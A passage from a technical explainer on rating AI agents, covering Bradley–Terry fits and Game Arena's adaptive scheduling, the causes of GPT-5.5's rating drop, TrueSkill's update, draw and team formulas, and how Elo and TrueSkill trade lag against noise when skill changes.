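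A prior also produces ratings for two groups that have never met, but only by pulling both towards the same average. A few games between the groups may not show which is stronger. If the only link is 20 even games between one member of each group, the offset between the groups is uncertain by at least ±152 points, however many games each group plays internally. Weak links also slow the calculation. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) proves that its speed depends crucially on how well the games connect the players.

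It makes sense to play each checkpoint from a long run against both near neighbours and some more distant ones. Before fitting the ratings, a program can check Ford's condition by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game and confirming that every player can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

### Draws and the first move

The simplest treatment of a draw is to count it as half a win for each side, as Game Arena does. Hunter also covers models that give draws a probability of their own. In Roger Davidson's version from 1970, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a draw are in the ratio

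$$\pi_i : \pi_j : \theta\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j},$$

where a larger θ means more draws. With θ = 2, equal players draw half their games. If one player is then 200 points stronger, it wins 41 per cent, draws 46 per cent and loses 13 per cent, for an average score of 0.64. Counting the draws as half-wins turns the same score into a lead of only 100 points. Both descriptions are usable, but ratings from one can't go in the same table as ratings from the other.

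Draws also make the scores less variable. If equal players draw half of 400 games, the interval is about ±24 points, but a formula that treats each draw as half a win and half a loss gives ±34. The bootstrap accounts for this automatically.

Moving first can improve a player's results as much as a good deal of training. Dark Hex, one of Game Arena's games, is a board game in which players can't see each other's stones. Plomecka and colleagues cite data in which the first player won 61.6 per cent of 2,424 games, an advantage of about 82 points. If A always moved first against an equally strong B, A would appear about 82 points stronger. The fit can account for this by multiplying the first player's strength by a constant, which is estimated along with the ratings.

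It is still better to have each pair play equally often in both orders. Game Arena does this by playing mirrored pairs of games, with the same random starting conditions and the players swapped, so that neither model benefits from a lucky start. Even with balanced orders, a fit that ignores the advantage slightly distorts the ratings. With an 82-point advantage, a true gap of 200 points would look like 190.

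### Choosing the next match

Playing every pair equally often wastes many games. The information a game adds about the rating gap between two players is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the favourite wins. This is 0.25 when the players are equal and about 0.01 when the favourite wins 99 per cent of the time, so one even game gives about as much information as 25 lopsided ones. Once we know that A is far ahead of B, further games between them will rarely change the order.

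To limit costs, Game Arena's organisers add new models as companies release them and then refit all the ratings in batches. Plomecka and colleagues contrast this with rating systems that follow a person's changing skill. Game Arena doesn't need such a system because each entry is a fixed version of a model. If the organisers change the harness (the software that presents the game to a model and reads its moves), the model enters again as a new player.

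The scheduler works on each game separately and runs about every four minutes. It fits the ratings with a prior and computes its confidence that it has a pair in the right order,

$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\text{estimated gap}|}{\text{standard error of the gap}}\right).$$

A pair that has never played has q = 0.5. Each pair starts with a target of T games in each order of play, which is 20 in most of the ten games, 40 in two and 100 in poker. While q is at most 0.95, the target stays at T. Above that, it falls to

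$$T\left[1 - \left(\frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}\right)^{3}\right],$$

rounded down. With T = 100, the target is 78 at q = 0.98 and 48 at q = 0.99. If the pair has already played more games than that, the scheduler asks for no more, but it can resume if later results reduce its confidence.

By November 2026, the 39 models had played 147,015 games, 61.7 per cent fewer than the 384,200 they would have played if every scheduled pair had reached its full target. This cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other played 96 per cent of their target, and pairs at least 500 points apart played 16 per cent.

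The organisers set the targets for practical reasons rather than deriving them from a required precision, and lower targets would have made the saving look smaller. The scheduler also counted each match in the two team games as four results, so its estimates of uncertainty fell too quickly there. This mistake barely affects the overall figure, because the saving in the other eight games was 61.9 per cent. Even with no saving in the team games, the total would have been 53.3 per cent.

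Plomecka and colleagues tested whether the skipped games mattered by replaying an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. In each of 200 replays, they shuffled the order of each pair's results and gave the scheduler only the results of the games it selected. The scheduler stopped after 1,462 games on average. They compared its ranking with the full tournament's and with rankings from the same number of games spread evenly over all pairs.

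| Compared with the full tournament | Scheduler | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Same five models on top | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical rating error (points) | 36.2 | 34.1 |
| Same model in first place | 22.5% | 53.0% |

The scheduler was better at ordering the models but no better at estimating their ratings. It also usually picked a different winner from the full tournament. This is less serious than it looks because even the full tournament's 6,120 games hadn't established which of its top two models was better. Their ratings were only 6.7 points apart, with an interval from −62 to +67.

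Some of the agreement in this test is built in, because the full tournament contains every game that the scheduler used. Simulations with known true skills avoid this problem. With 30 simulated models, the scheduler put 97.4 per cent of pairs in the true order. Spreading the same number of games evenly gave 96.7 per cent, and the full schedule, which used many more games, gave 98.1 per cent.

Rowland and colleagues describe another stopping rule, for a different ranking method. It samples each comparison until the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. The number of games needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If two players are exactly equal, no such rule is guaranteed to stop, so a fixed cap like Game Arena's is necessary.

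There is less evidence about which match to choose next. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 methods on this problem. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method chooses a task and two agents, sees one noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. The team tested the methods on simulated data and on the scores of eight players in 57 Atari games. They measured the error in each method's top three agents and their order on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged it over all the rounds.

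Batch Elo with randomly chosen pairs was consistently reliable, with an error of 0.033 on Atari, and online Elo was slightly worse at 0.037. Soft Condorcet Optimization did best, at 0.019. It also used randomly chosen pairs, but it fits ratings to minimise a smoothed count of disagreements with the results. The Atari test probably favoured it, because the "true" ranking was the one that disagreed least with the 57 separate game rankings, which is close to what this method optimises for.

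The methods that chose their matches more actively showed no clear benefit. One that selected tasks and agents using game theory had an error of 0.241, apparently because it concentrated on tasks with unusual rankings. Another, which favoured agents with high average scores or few games, did well on simulated data but had an error of 0.242 on Atari. Simple averaging with random choices did equally badly on Atari, so the problem is probably averaging scores across different games.

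A third method chose a representative subset of tasks and had the lowest error on simulated data when the tasks differed widely. But its best setting kept all 50 tasks, so Lanctot and colleagues suggest the benefit may have come from how it combined the results. They left uncertainty sampling, the approach closest to Game Arena's, for future work, so for now the chess replay and the simulations are better evidence for it. Random pairing is a sound default for anyone who doesn't want to build a scheduler.

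### Why GPT-5.5 lost 27 points

Game Arena also publishes a unified rating for each model, from one Bradley–Terry fit that gives each of the ten games the same total weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the first release, which had 23 models, with a rating of 310.6. In the November release, which had 39 models, its rating was 283.6. The 95 per cent intervals, 302–319 and 277–290, do not overlap, so luck in the games is unlikely to explain the drop.

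GPT-5.5's own harness didn't change either. Plomecka and colleagues list it among 15 models whose entries stayed the same. The organisers set the scale by shifting the new ratings so that the average of these 15 stayed at 165.49. In the first release, they had set the weakest model to zero. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 would have been rated 205.8, an apparent fall of 105 points, mostly because the weakest model in the new pool was stronger.

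The opposition did change. Sixteen new models joined, and eight of the original 23 entered again with an updated harness. The organisers dropped the games of those eight models' old entries, and the new entries were between 21 and 101 points stronger than the old ones. So GPT-5.5's rating now rests partly on games against different players.

A model can be far ahead of an opponent in chess and level with it in bargaining, so a unified rating for all ten games is a compromise, and new opponents can change it by more than chance. Plomecka and colleagues found that the compromise depends on how many of a model's games are lopsided and how many are close. In a simulation, they removed each model and added it back with more of its games against closely matched opponents. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points lower, although their simulated strength in each game was the same as before.

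The other unchanged models' ratings fit this explanation. The strongest mostly fell and the weakest mostly rose, so the range across all 15 shrank from 248 points to 202. A straight line fitted to the other 14 models' changes predicts that a model with GPT-5.5's original rating would fall about 15 points. More than half of its fall therefore seems to come from a general compression of the scale, and the rest may reflect its results against particular newcomers.

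The change in opponents is the best explanation for the fall, but Plomecka and colleagues don't show how much of it came from the 16 new models, the eight re-entered ones or the altered mix of games. Someone with the game records could estimate this by refitting the November ratings without each group in turn. The order of the unchanged models changed much less than their ratings, with only 2 of the 105 pairs switching places.

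## Updating a belief after every game with TrueSkill

A batch fit suits a finished table of results, while an open ladder keeps gaining new entries and people want to see a rating after every game. Elo can update ratings after each game, but with a single K-factor it gives a new result the same weight whether the player has played two games or two thousand. Chess federations handle this by calling a rating provisional until the player has, say, 20 games.

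TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each player. The mean μ is the best estimate of the player's skill, and the uncertainty σ starts large and usually shrinks as results come in. Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel developed the system for Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, which began using it with the Xbox 360 in November 2005. Mark Glickman's Glicko system had already added an uncertainty to chess ratings, but it rates only games between two players. Many Xbox games, and some of the games that AI agents now play, involve teams or eight players at once. TextArena rates its players with a modified version of TrueSkill, described in *How We Calculate TrueSkill*.

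### Skills, performances and results

Before a game, TrueSkill represents the belief about each player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The rest of the model is Thurstone's, with performance noise β. Guo, Sanner and colleagues (2012), in *Score-based Bayesian Skill Learning*, give the resulting forecast:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}\right), \qquad c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

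c combines the random variation in both players' performances (2β²) with our uncertainty about their skills. If we knew both skills exactly, a lead of one β would mean a 76 per cent chance of winning. Between two new players, the same lead in μ gives only 62 per cent, because either estimate could be far off.

On Xbox Live, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.333. The performance noise, β, is half the starting σ, or about 4.167. Elo set this noise at 200 points, so one TrueSkill unit equals about 48 Elo points and a new player's σ equals 400.

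The starting μ of 25 is a convention, but the ratio of the starting σ to β is an assumption about how widely skills vary. The Xbox ratio seems to suit human players. Microsoft Research tracked about 650,000 of them over 2.8 million games, and no player's μ ever moved more than four starting σ from the centre. Skill may vary more widely among versions of an agent that range from random moves to expert play. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025) recommends a starting σ large enough to include every plausible skill, and the accompanying software sets it to six times β. With that setting, the winner's μ rises by 3.3β after a first game between two new players, compared with 1.0β under the Xbox settings.

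### Replacing the exact answer with a bell curve

After a game, Bayes' rule gives the new belief. For each possible value of the winner's skill, we multiply the old belief by the probability that a player of that skill would have won. Landfried and Mocskos compare this to a filter, because it leaves the belief in high values, where a win was likely, almost unchanged and removes most of the belief in low values.

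After a game, the exact belief about a player's skill leans slightly to one side, so it is no longer a bell curve. Winn explains in *Inferring the players' skills* that this is a practical problem because describing the exact belief takes four numbers after one game, six after two, and more as games continue.

After each game, TrueSkill replaces the exact belief about a player's skill with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance, and uses that curve as the starting belief for the next game. In a two-player game, the new mean μ and standard deviation σ are exact given the beliefs before the game, and only the shape is approximate. The error in shape is small. After a first game between two new players, the exact belief about the winner's skill has a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness, which is 0 for a bell curve) of only 0.09.

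### The two-player update

Let t = (μ<sub>winner</sub> − μ<sub>loser</sub>)/c, which is positive if the favourite won and negative after an upset. Without draws, the update that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out for the winner, together with its mirror image for the loser, is

$$\mu_{\text{winner}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{winner}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{winner}}^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_{\text{loser}} \leftarrow \mu_{\text{loser}} - \frac{\sigma_{\text{loser}}^2}{c}\,v(t),$$

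$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left[1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,w(t)\right] \text{ for each player},$$

$$v(t) = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w(t) = v(t)\,\bigl(v(t) + t\bigr),$$

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t.

The factor v measures how surprising the result is. It is 0.06 when the winner was a strong favourite (t = 2), 0.80 when the players looked equal and 2.37 when the winner was a clear outsider (t = −2). The factor σ²/c acts as the K-factor, except that each player has their own, which is larger the more uncertain that player's skill is. An uncertain opponent makes c larger and the step smaller, because beating a player of unknown skill is weaker evidence of the winner's own skill.

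The factor w, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much uncertainty the game removes. At the same three values of t, w is 0.11, 0.64 and 0.89, so an upset removes much more uncertainty than an expected result.

For two new players, c = √(2 × 17.36 + 2 × 69.44) = 13.18 and t = 0, so v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. The winner's mean rises by 69.44/13.18 × 0.798 = 4.21 to 29.21, and the loser's falls by the same amount to 20.79. The update multiplies both variances by 1 − 0.4 × 0.637 = 0.745, so both σ fall from 8.33 to 7.19. On the Elo scale, each player moves about 200 points, compared with 16 in an Elo game between equally rated players with K = 32.

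A new player has a 31 per cent chance of beating a player whose rating has settled at μ = 30 and σ = 1.

| | New player's μ | New player's σ | Settled player's μ | Settled player's σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 25.00 | 8.33 | 30.00 | 1.00 |
| If the new player wins | 32.67 | 6.00 | 29.89 | 1.00 |
| If the settled player wins | 21.51 | 6.76 | 30.05 | 1.00 |

After the upset, the new player gains 7.67 and the settled player loses 0.11. These changes are in the same 69 to 1 ratio as the players' variances. If both players had been settled, with σ = 1, the same upset would have moved each of them by 0.23, or 11 Elo points.

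The table also shows that TrueSkill can change the total of all ratings, whereas Elo keeps it constant when everyone has the same K-factor. Under TrueSkill's forecast, each player's expected rating change is still zero, since a 31 per cent chance of gaining 7.67 cancels a 69 per cent chance of losing 3.49.

### Draws

To allow for draws, TrueSkill adds a margin ε. A player wins only by outperforming the opponent by more than ε, and any smaller difference is a draw. The margin follows from how often equal players draw:

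$$P(\text{draw}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_1 + n_2}\;\beta}\right) - 1,$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of players on the two sides. If two equal players draw 10 per cent of their games, ε is 0.74 on the Xbox scale.

For a win, we use the same v and w but evaluate them at t − ε/c. For a draw, writing e for ε/c and taking either player's lead as t, they become

$$v = \frac{\varphi(e + t) - \varphi(e - t)}{\Phi(e - t) - \Phi(-e - t)}, \qquad w = v^2 + \frac{(e - t)\,\varphi(e - t) + (e + t)\,\varphi(e + t)}{\Phi(e - t) - \Phi(-e - t)}.$$

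A draw brings the two means closer together. If the new player above had drawn with the settled one, the new player's μ would have risen from 25 to about 28.3 and the settled player's would have dropped to 29.95.

A draw can also reduce σ more than a win does, because it limits a player's skill from above and below. Heungsub Lee's Python package *trueskill* gives two new players a σ of 7.17 when one beats the other and 6.46 when they draw. For the earlier example, the package gives the winner 29.40 instead of 29.21, mainly because its default draw probability for equal players is 10 per cent.

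TrueSkill uses the same draw margin at every level of skill, so in the model the chance of a draw depends only on the gap between the players' skills. Microsoft Research acknowledges that this is wrong for chess, where strong players draw with each other more often than beginners do.

### Teams and games with many players

A team's performance in TrueSkill is the sum of its members' performances. The two-player update also works for two teams if each team's total μ replaces the player's μ in the formula for t, and c² becomes the sum of σ² + β² over everyone in the game. Each player's own σ² then determines their share of the gain or loss. If four new players play two against two, each winner gains 2.97 and every σ falls only to 7.78, because the result reveals less about each player than a one-on-one game would. If a new player and a settled one win together, the new player gets nearly all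 the gain.

Game results can't distinguish the skills of two players who always play on the same team, so anyone rating agents in a team game has to vary the partners. Adding up the members' performances is also only one way to model a team's performance. Winn suggests in *Extensions to the core model* using the best member's performance for a race in which only the fastest member counts.

When a game has more than two teams, the result is an order of finish. TrueSkill compares only neighbours in that order, because if the first team beat the second and the second beat the third, the first also beat the third. It does the calculation on a factor graph, a diagram in which circles stand for unknown quantities and squares for the rules that connect them. Messages pass along the connections, each a bell curve that summarises what one part of the graph implies about a neighbouring quantity.

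Herbrich and colleagues use a game in which player 1 finishes first and a team of players 2 and 3 draws with player 4. The calculation goes like this:

1. Start from the beliefs about the four skills. Add β² to each variance to get the performances, add players 2 and 3 together, and subtract neighbouring teams to get two differences.
2. Apply the result. The first difference must be greater than ε, and the second must lie between −ε and ε. This cuts off part of each bell curve, so replace what is left with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. Then divide out the belief that went in, so that the message carries only the news from the result.
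3. The team of players 2 and 3 belongs to both comparisons, so news from one changes the other. Go back and forth between them until the numbers stop changing.
4. Send the messages back up to the four skills and multiply each by the original belief.

This method is called expectation propagation. Under it, a player's rating can depend on the order in which other people finish. In one of Winn's examples, Jill is a new player, Fred is an established one, and Steve, whom the ratings favour, comes last. Steve's rating falls further if Fred beats Jill than if Jill beats Fred. In the first case, Jill's skill has to be below Fred's well-known level, and Steve's has to be below hers.

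Games with many players are informative. Microsoft Research lists the ratings after eight new players have played one free-for-all:

| Place | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 36.8 | 5.75 |
| 2nd | 32.2 | 5.13 |
| 3rd | 29.1 | 4.94 |
| 4th | 26.3 | 4.87 |

The other four places mirror these around 25. The players in the middle have the smallest σ because opponents finished both above and below them, while the winner could be much better than the result shows.

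Microsoft Research also estimates how many games each player needs. With t teams of p players and n players to put in order, the minimum is

$$\frac{t\,p\,\log_2 n}{\log_2(t!)}.$$

The numerator reflects the information needed to rank all the players, and the denominator is the information in one game's finishing order. The published figures, which match n = 50, are 3 games for an eight-player free-for-all, 12 for two players, 46 for four against four and 91 for eight against eight. They assume that the better side always wins, and the actual numbers can be up to three times higher.

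### The displayed value

Xbox leaderboards show μ − 3σ instead of μ to keep the top places for players whose high skill is well established. A new player starts at 25 − 3 × 8.333 = 0 and rises by winning or by playing enough for σ to shrink. Herbrich and colleagues describe the value as the lowest 1 per cent point of the belief, but it is more cautious than that, since only 0.13 per cent of a bell curve lies more than three standard deviations below the mean.

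Ranking players by μ − 3σ instead of μ can reverse their order. After the upset above, the new player ranks higher by μ (32.7 against 29.9) but lower by the displayed value, μ − 3σ (14.7 against 26.9). Both orders are valid, since μ is the best guess of a player's skill and μ − 3σ also favors players whose skill is known more precisely.

The score μ − 3σ is a poor basis for comparing checkpoints that have played different numbers of games, because σ usually shrinks as a checkpoint plays more. An older checkpoint could stay ahead of a better new one just because it has played more. An organiser can avoid this by giving every checkpoint a similar number of games or by publishing μ and σ separately.

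A player can also drop in rank after a win. One player complained to Microsoft of falling about 50 places after winning a race against three lower-ranked opponents. TrueSkill slightly increases σ before each game because skill may have changed (the drift τ), and an expected win provides too little information to bring it back down. The player's μ hardly moved while σ grew, so μ − 3σ fell.

### Match quality

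To choose opponents, TrueSkill uses the chance that two players would draw, divided by the chance for two equal players whose skills we know exactly. As the draw margin shrinks towards zero, this ratio becomes

$$q = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{c^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_A - \mu_B)^2}{2c^2}\right).$$

The square root lowers the quality when the skills are uncertain, and the exponential lowers it when the means are far apart. Two new players have q = 0.447. This figure is relative to how often players of equal skill draw, so if they draw 10 per cent of the time, two new players have about a 4.5 per cent chance of drawing. Lee's package nevertheless reports it as a "44.7% chance to draw".

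A new player and an established average player have a match quality of about 0.58, although their displayed values are more than 20 levels apart. Microsoft Research contrasts this pair with a new player and an established bad player, whose displayed values are one level apart but whose match quality is 0.057.

Herbrich and colleagues point out that an unpredictable game is also an informative one, so good matchmaking and efficient measurement have the same goal. This holds when choosing an opponent for a particular player, but not when choosing a pair from the whole pool. A game against a settled opponent of equal μ, with σ = 1, reduces a new player's σ to 6.34, compared with 7.19 against another newcomer, and q is higher for the settled opponent. But two players with equal μ who both have σ = 1 have a q of 0.97, the highest value so far, and their game would reduce each σ by less than 1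 per cent. A scheduler that always chose the pair with the highest q would therefore keep choosing players whose ratings are already the most certain.

### TrueSkill and Elo on Halo 2

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test release of Halo 2, a shooting game. Their version of Elo used a bell curve and a K-factor of 24. For teams and larger games, it treated the result as a set of two-player duels and averaged the updates. The error in the table is the percentage of teams that each system put in the wrong order before the game.

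| Game mode | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, on TrueSkill's close games | TrueSkill, on Elo's close games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head to Head | 33.24 | 32.44 | 40.57 | 30.83 |
| Free for All (8 players) | 32.14 | 30.82 | 38.30 | 35.64 |
| Large Teams (8 against 8) | 39.49 | 38.15 | 44.12 | 29.94 |
| Small Teams (4 against 4) | 34.92 | 35.23 | 42.55 | 37.17 |

On all games, TrueSkill's error rate was 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points lower than Elo's in three modes and 0.3 points higher in Small Teams. The paper gives no margins of error. Winn, in *A solution*, uses 5,915 head-to-head games from Halo 2, and an error rate measured on that many games has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The difference between the systems is more precise than that because both were tested on the same games, but a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

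For the last two columns, each system picked the 20 per cent of games that it rated most evenly matched, and the other system predicted the results. If the games really were even, they would be hard to predict. Elo did badly on TrueSkill's picks in every mode. TrueSkill did better on Elo's picks in Head to Head and Large Teams than it had done on all games, so many of the games that Elo rated as close were not. The test may have favoured TrueSkill, because its match quality score is lower for players with uncertain ratings, while Elo could only look for a small difference in ratings.

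A separate test used draws, which should be most common in even games. Ranking games by TrueSkill's match quality identified the drawn games better than Elo's ranking did in Free for All and Head to Head, but it failed in Small Teams. Herbrich and colleagues suggest that adding up the players' performances may be the wrong model there, because most of those games were Capture the Flag, in which a team has to steal the opponents' flag. They offer this explanation only for the draw test, but it might also apply to the 0.3 points in the table.

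TrueSkill's clearest advantage over Elo was speed. In *Ranking and Matchmaking*, Graepel and Herbrich (2006) report that two of the best Free for All players reached a stable TrueSkill rating after about ten games, while Elo with a small step needed more than 100. A larger step made Elo faster but noisier. Among players with at least 50 games, the two systems' ratings had begun to look alike. Graepel and Herbrich note that Elo's step could shrink as a player gains experience, which would remove part of the difference. TrueSkill's speed is valuable for a ladder where new agents arrive every day, but it matters much less for frozen versions with thousands of games each.

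Both systems ignore the score. Graepel and Herbrich defend this as a deliberate choice, since a player who is behind may sensibly take risks that lead to a heavier defeat, and penalizing those risks would discourage good play. Guo and colleagues, however, built versions of TrueSkill that use scores and tested them on English football, Australian football and Halo 2. When data were limited, these versions estimated the chances of winning more accurately than the original. For online shooters, *TrueSkill 2* later added statistics such as each player's kills.

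### What σ covers

Under the model's assumptions, σ measures only how far the estimate may be off because the player has played too few games. After 100 even games against opponents with well-known ratings, and without drift, a new player's σ falls to about 0.74. That is 35 Elo points, which matches the standard error for 100 even games from the formula in the section on choosing what to rate.

A player's σ is less reliable when the opponents' skills are also uncertain. A game links the beliefs about its two players, so later evidence that the loser is strong should also raise the estimate of the winner's skill. TrueSkill discards this link. It stores only μ and σ for each player and, as Winn explains, updates a player only after that player's own games. A batch fit keeps the links in its covariance matrix and revises every player's estimate.

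As an extreme case, suppose two new players play 100 even games against each other and nobody else. TrueSkill reduces each σ to about 0.8. An exact calculation would leave each at 5.9, because games between two players give no information about their average skill. TrueSkill overstates the uncertainty in the gap between them, however. The gap's exact standard deviation is 0.74, but combining the two σ as if the players' skills were independent gives 1.1.

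The σ of each agent can also be small even when the agents belong to two groups that never play each other, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Landfried and Mocskos warn that TrueSkill's comparisons between poorly connected communities may be wrong.

A small σ doesn't mean that the model fits, either. Every result shrinks σ before any drift is added, even if the results contradict one another, and an upset shrinks it more than an expected win does. Landfried and Mocskos give an example with three new players, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With μ starting at 0, σ at 6 and β at 1, TrueSkill ends with A at −2.7, B at 0.1 and C at 0.2, although each has one win and one loss. The difference comes from the order of the games and is smaller than σ, which is still around 4. But if A always beat B, B always beat C and C always beat A, σ would keep falling as they played more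 games, while TrueSkill would wrongly predict a roughly even game for every pairing.

TrueSkill uses the same β, the spread of a player's performance from game to game, for everyone. Winn notes that some players are probably more consistent than others and that an occasional very bad day may be more likely than an equally good one. An agent that usually plays well but sometimes crashes would fit this description. More games would reduce its σ, but a bell curve would describe its results no better.

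σ also doesn't account for changes in the opponent pool. If a frozen version has played 900 games against one set of opponents and 100 against another, its μ mostly reflects its results against the first set. In Game Arena, σ would have given no more warning of GPT-5.5's fall than the confidence interval did.

Without drift, TrueSkill assumes that a player's skill never changes, which is its most serious omission for a learning agent. In *Allowing the skills to vary*, Winn simulated a pool of 100 players in which 99 had fixed skills and one, called Elliot, started at 110 and improved in steps. TrueSkill without drift treated all of Elliot's games as evidence about a single fixed skill. His σ became small, so his μ moved slowly, and his true skill rose more than one σ above it. Beta testers of the Xbox system had met the same problem, with some players stuck at low ratings even though they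 had improved a lot.

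## Following skill that changes: speed against noise

Elliot's rating got stuck because TrueSkill without drift gives a game from long ago as much weight as a recent one. To follow a changing player, a rating system has to give old results less weight. The faster it discounts them, the fewer games each rating effectively depends on, and the more luck affects the rating. Elo sets this balance between speed and noise with its K-factor, and TrueSkill with its drift τ.

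### Lag and noise in Elo

Suppose an agent gains g Elo points of true skill per game. It always plays frozen opponents of about its own strength, whose ratings we know and hold constant. (The next section covers opponents that are also improving, whose ratings are a further source of error.) The agent's lag L is its true skill minus its rating.

Near an even game, each point of rating gap changes the expected score by

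$$a = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\times\frac{1}{4} \approx 0.00144.$$

An agent that is underrated by L points therefore scores aL more per game than its rating predicts, and the Elo update adds KaL points to its rating on average. The rating keeps pace with the agent once this equals g, so the steady lag is

$$L = \frac{g}{Ka} \approx \frac{695\,g}{K}.$$

Luck adds noise. In an even game the score is always half a point above or below its expected value, so luck moves the rating by K/2 up or down. Later games gradually correct this error, each multiplying it by 1 − Ka on average. The variance V of the noise is steady when each game adds as much as it removes:

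$$V = (1-Ka)^2\,V + \frac{K^2}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V \approx \frac{K}{8a} \approx 87K.$$

A larger K reduces the lag but increases the noise. For an agent that gains one point per game, the figures in Elo points are:

| K | Lag | Noise (standard deviation) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 30 | 76 |
| 16 | 43 | 37 | 57 |
| 22 | 32 | 44 | 54 |
| 32 | 22 | 53 | 58 |
| 64 | 11 | 76 | 77 |

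The total error is √(L² + V), and it is smallest at

$$K \approx 22\,g^{2/3}.$$

An agent that learns eight times as fast needs a K four times as large, and even then its total error is about twice as big. The exact value of K isn't critical, since any K between 16 and 32 gives a total error within four points of the minimum in this example.

Measured in games, the lag is 695/K, however fast the agent learns. At K = 32 the rating describes the agent as it was about 22 games ago, and at K = 10 as it was about 70 games ago. Playing more games doesn't reduce the lag, because the agent's skill keeps changing.

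Lag can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the agent in the example is really 15 points stronger than a frozen version whose rating is exact. At K = 32, its average rating would be 7 points lower than the frozen version's. Two agents that learn at the same speed lag by the same amount, so comparing their ratings is fairer.

### Choosing K from data

We rarely know g in advance, but we can try several values of K on past games and keep the one whose ratings best predicted the next result. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, did this with 4.6 million two-player games of Ludo, a dice game, among about 321,000 people. They compared four schedules for K, three of which reduce it as a player gains experience. One of these set K to 60 for the first five games, 30 for the next five and 16 after that.

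The choice of schedule and cut-off hardly affected the F1 score, a measure of prediction quality that runs from 0 to 1. Every combination scored between 0.548 and 0.554. Several tied for first, and Maitra and colleagues chose one at random. Dice make Ludo results hard to predict with any ratings, which probably explains part of why the scores were so close.

Choosing K this way is also hard in games that depend more on skill. In the example above, using K = 10 instead of 22 raises the total rating error from 54 points to 76. The typical error in forecasting an even game then rises from about 8 percentage points to about 11, a difference so small that it takes many games to detect.

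Lowering K with experience works well for a player whose skill is stable but unknown, but poorly for a learning agent, which may still be improving quickly after its tenth game. Once K has fallen to 16, the rating of an agent that gains one point of skill per game lags its true skill by 43 points, and the rating of one that gains three points per game lags by about 130.

### What TrueSkill's drift can follow

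TrueSkill handles changing skill by adding τ² to each player's variance before every game. Herbrich and colleagues set τ to one hundredth of a new player's σ, or about 0.083 on the Xbox scale. Each result then reduces the variance. After roughly 200 even games the two effects balance, and σ stays at about 0.78.

The update formulas give a simple result for such a settled player. If s is the uncertainty just before an even game, the balance requires s⁴w/c² = τ². At t = 0, w equals v², so the change in μ is

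$$\frac{s^2}{c}\,v = \tau.$$

A settled player's μ therefore moves by about 0.083 after each even game, or 4 Elo points, the same as in Elo with K = 8. Because β is 50 times τ, a player whose skill has risen by one β needs at least 50 games for the rating to catch up, even if they win every one.

A real player would take longer, because someone who is suddenly one β stronger wins only about 76 per cent of games against opponents who match the old rating, and the advantage shrinks as the rating rises. The rating takes about 65 games to make up half of the change and about 210 to make up 90 per cent. Microsoft Research designed the system to follow a substantial change in skill in 50 to 100 games, which fits these figures if following a change means making up about half of it or a little more.

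With the default drift, the rating of an agent that gains one Elo point per game lags 91 points behind its true skill. The agent's σ is equivalent to only 38 points, so the lag is more than two σ, and σ does not account for it.

Raising τ reduces the lag but has drawbacks. All figures in this table are in Elo points except τ and the number of games.

| τ | σ once settled | Lag at one point per game | Noise | Games to make up half of a 200-point jump |
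|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 (default) | 38 | 91 | 27 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 65 | 30 | 47 | 22 |
| 0.83 | 118 | 10 | 90 | 7 |

Of these three settings, τ = 0.25 has the smallest total error for this agent, at 56 points. The other two have total errors of more than 90 points, the default τ because of lag and the largest τ because of noise.

A large τ doesn't help in rating frozen versions, because their skill doesn't change. With τ at 0.25, a frozen version's rating would keep fluctuating around its true skill with a standard deviation of 47 points, however many games it played. The cautious value μ − 3σ would also stay far below μ, by nearly 200 points at τ = 0.25 and about 350 at τ = 0.83. It makes more sense to set τ to zero for frozen versions and use a positive value only for agents that are still learning.

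Winn shows that with drift added, Elliot's rating follows his rising skill much better. But the simulation uses a drift of 0.4 and a performance noise of 5. That ratio of drift to noise is four times the Xbox default, so the simulation doesn't show that his rating would have kept up under the default settings.

### A proof that Elo can track changing skills

The calculations above assume one learning agent and opponents of known strength. Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities for Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains*, proves a more general result for a pool of players whose skills may all change. At each step, two players are drawn at random, the Bradley–Terry model gives the odds of the result, and Elo updates both ratings. The skills average zero, and both skills and ratings stay between −M and M.

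Let X<sub>t</sub> be the list of Elo ratings after t games and ρ<sub>t</sub> the list of true skills. Zanetti uses natural logarithms, so the step size η is K/173.7. The expected total squared error over all players satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_t - \rho_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1-\kappa)^{t-1}\,\lVert X_0 - \rho_1\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\Delta}{\kappa} \;+\; \frac{2\eta^2}{\kappa}.$$

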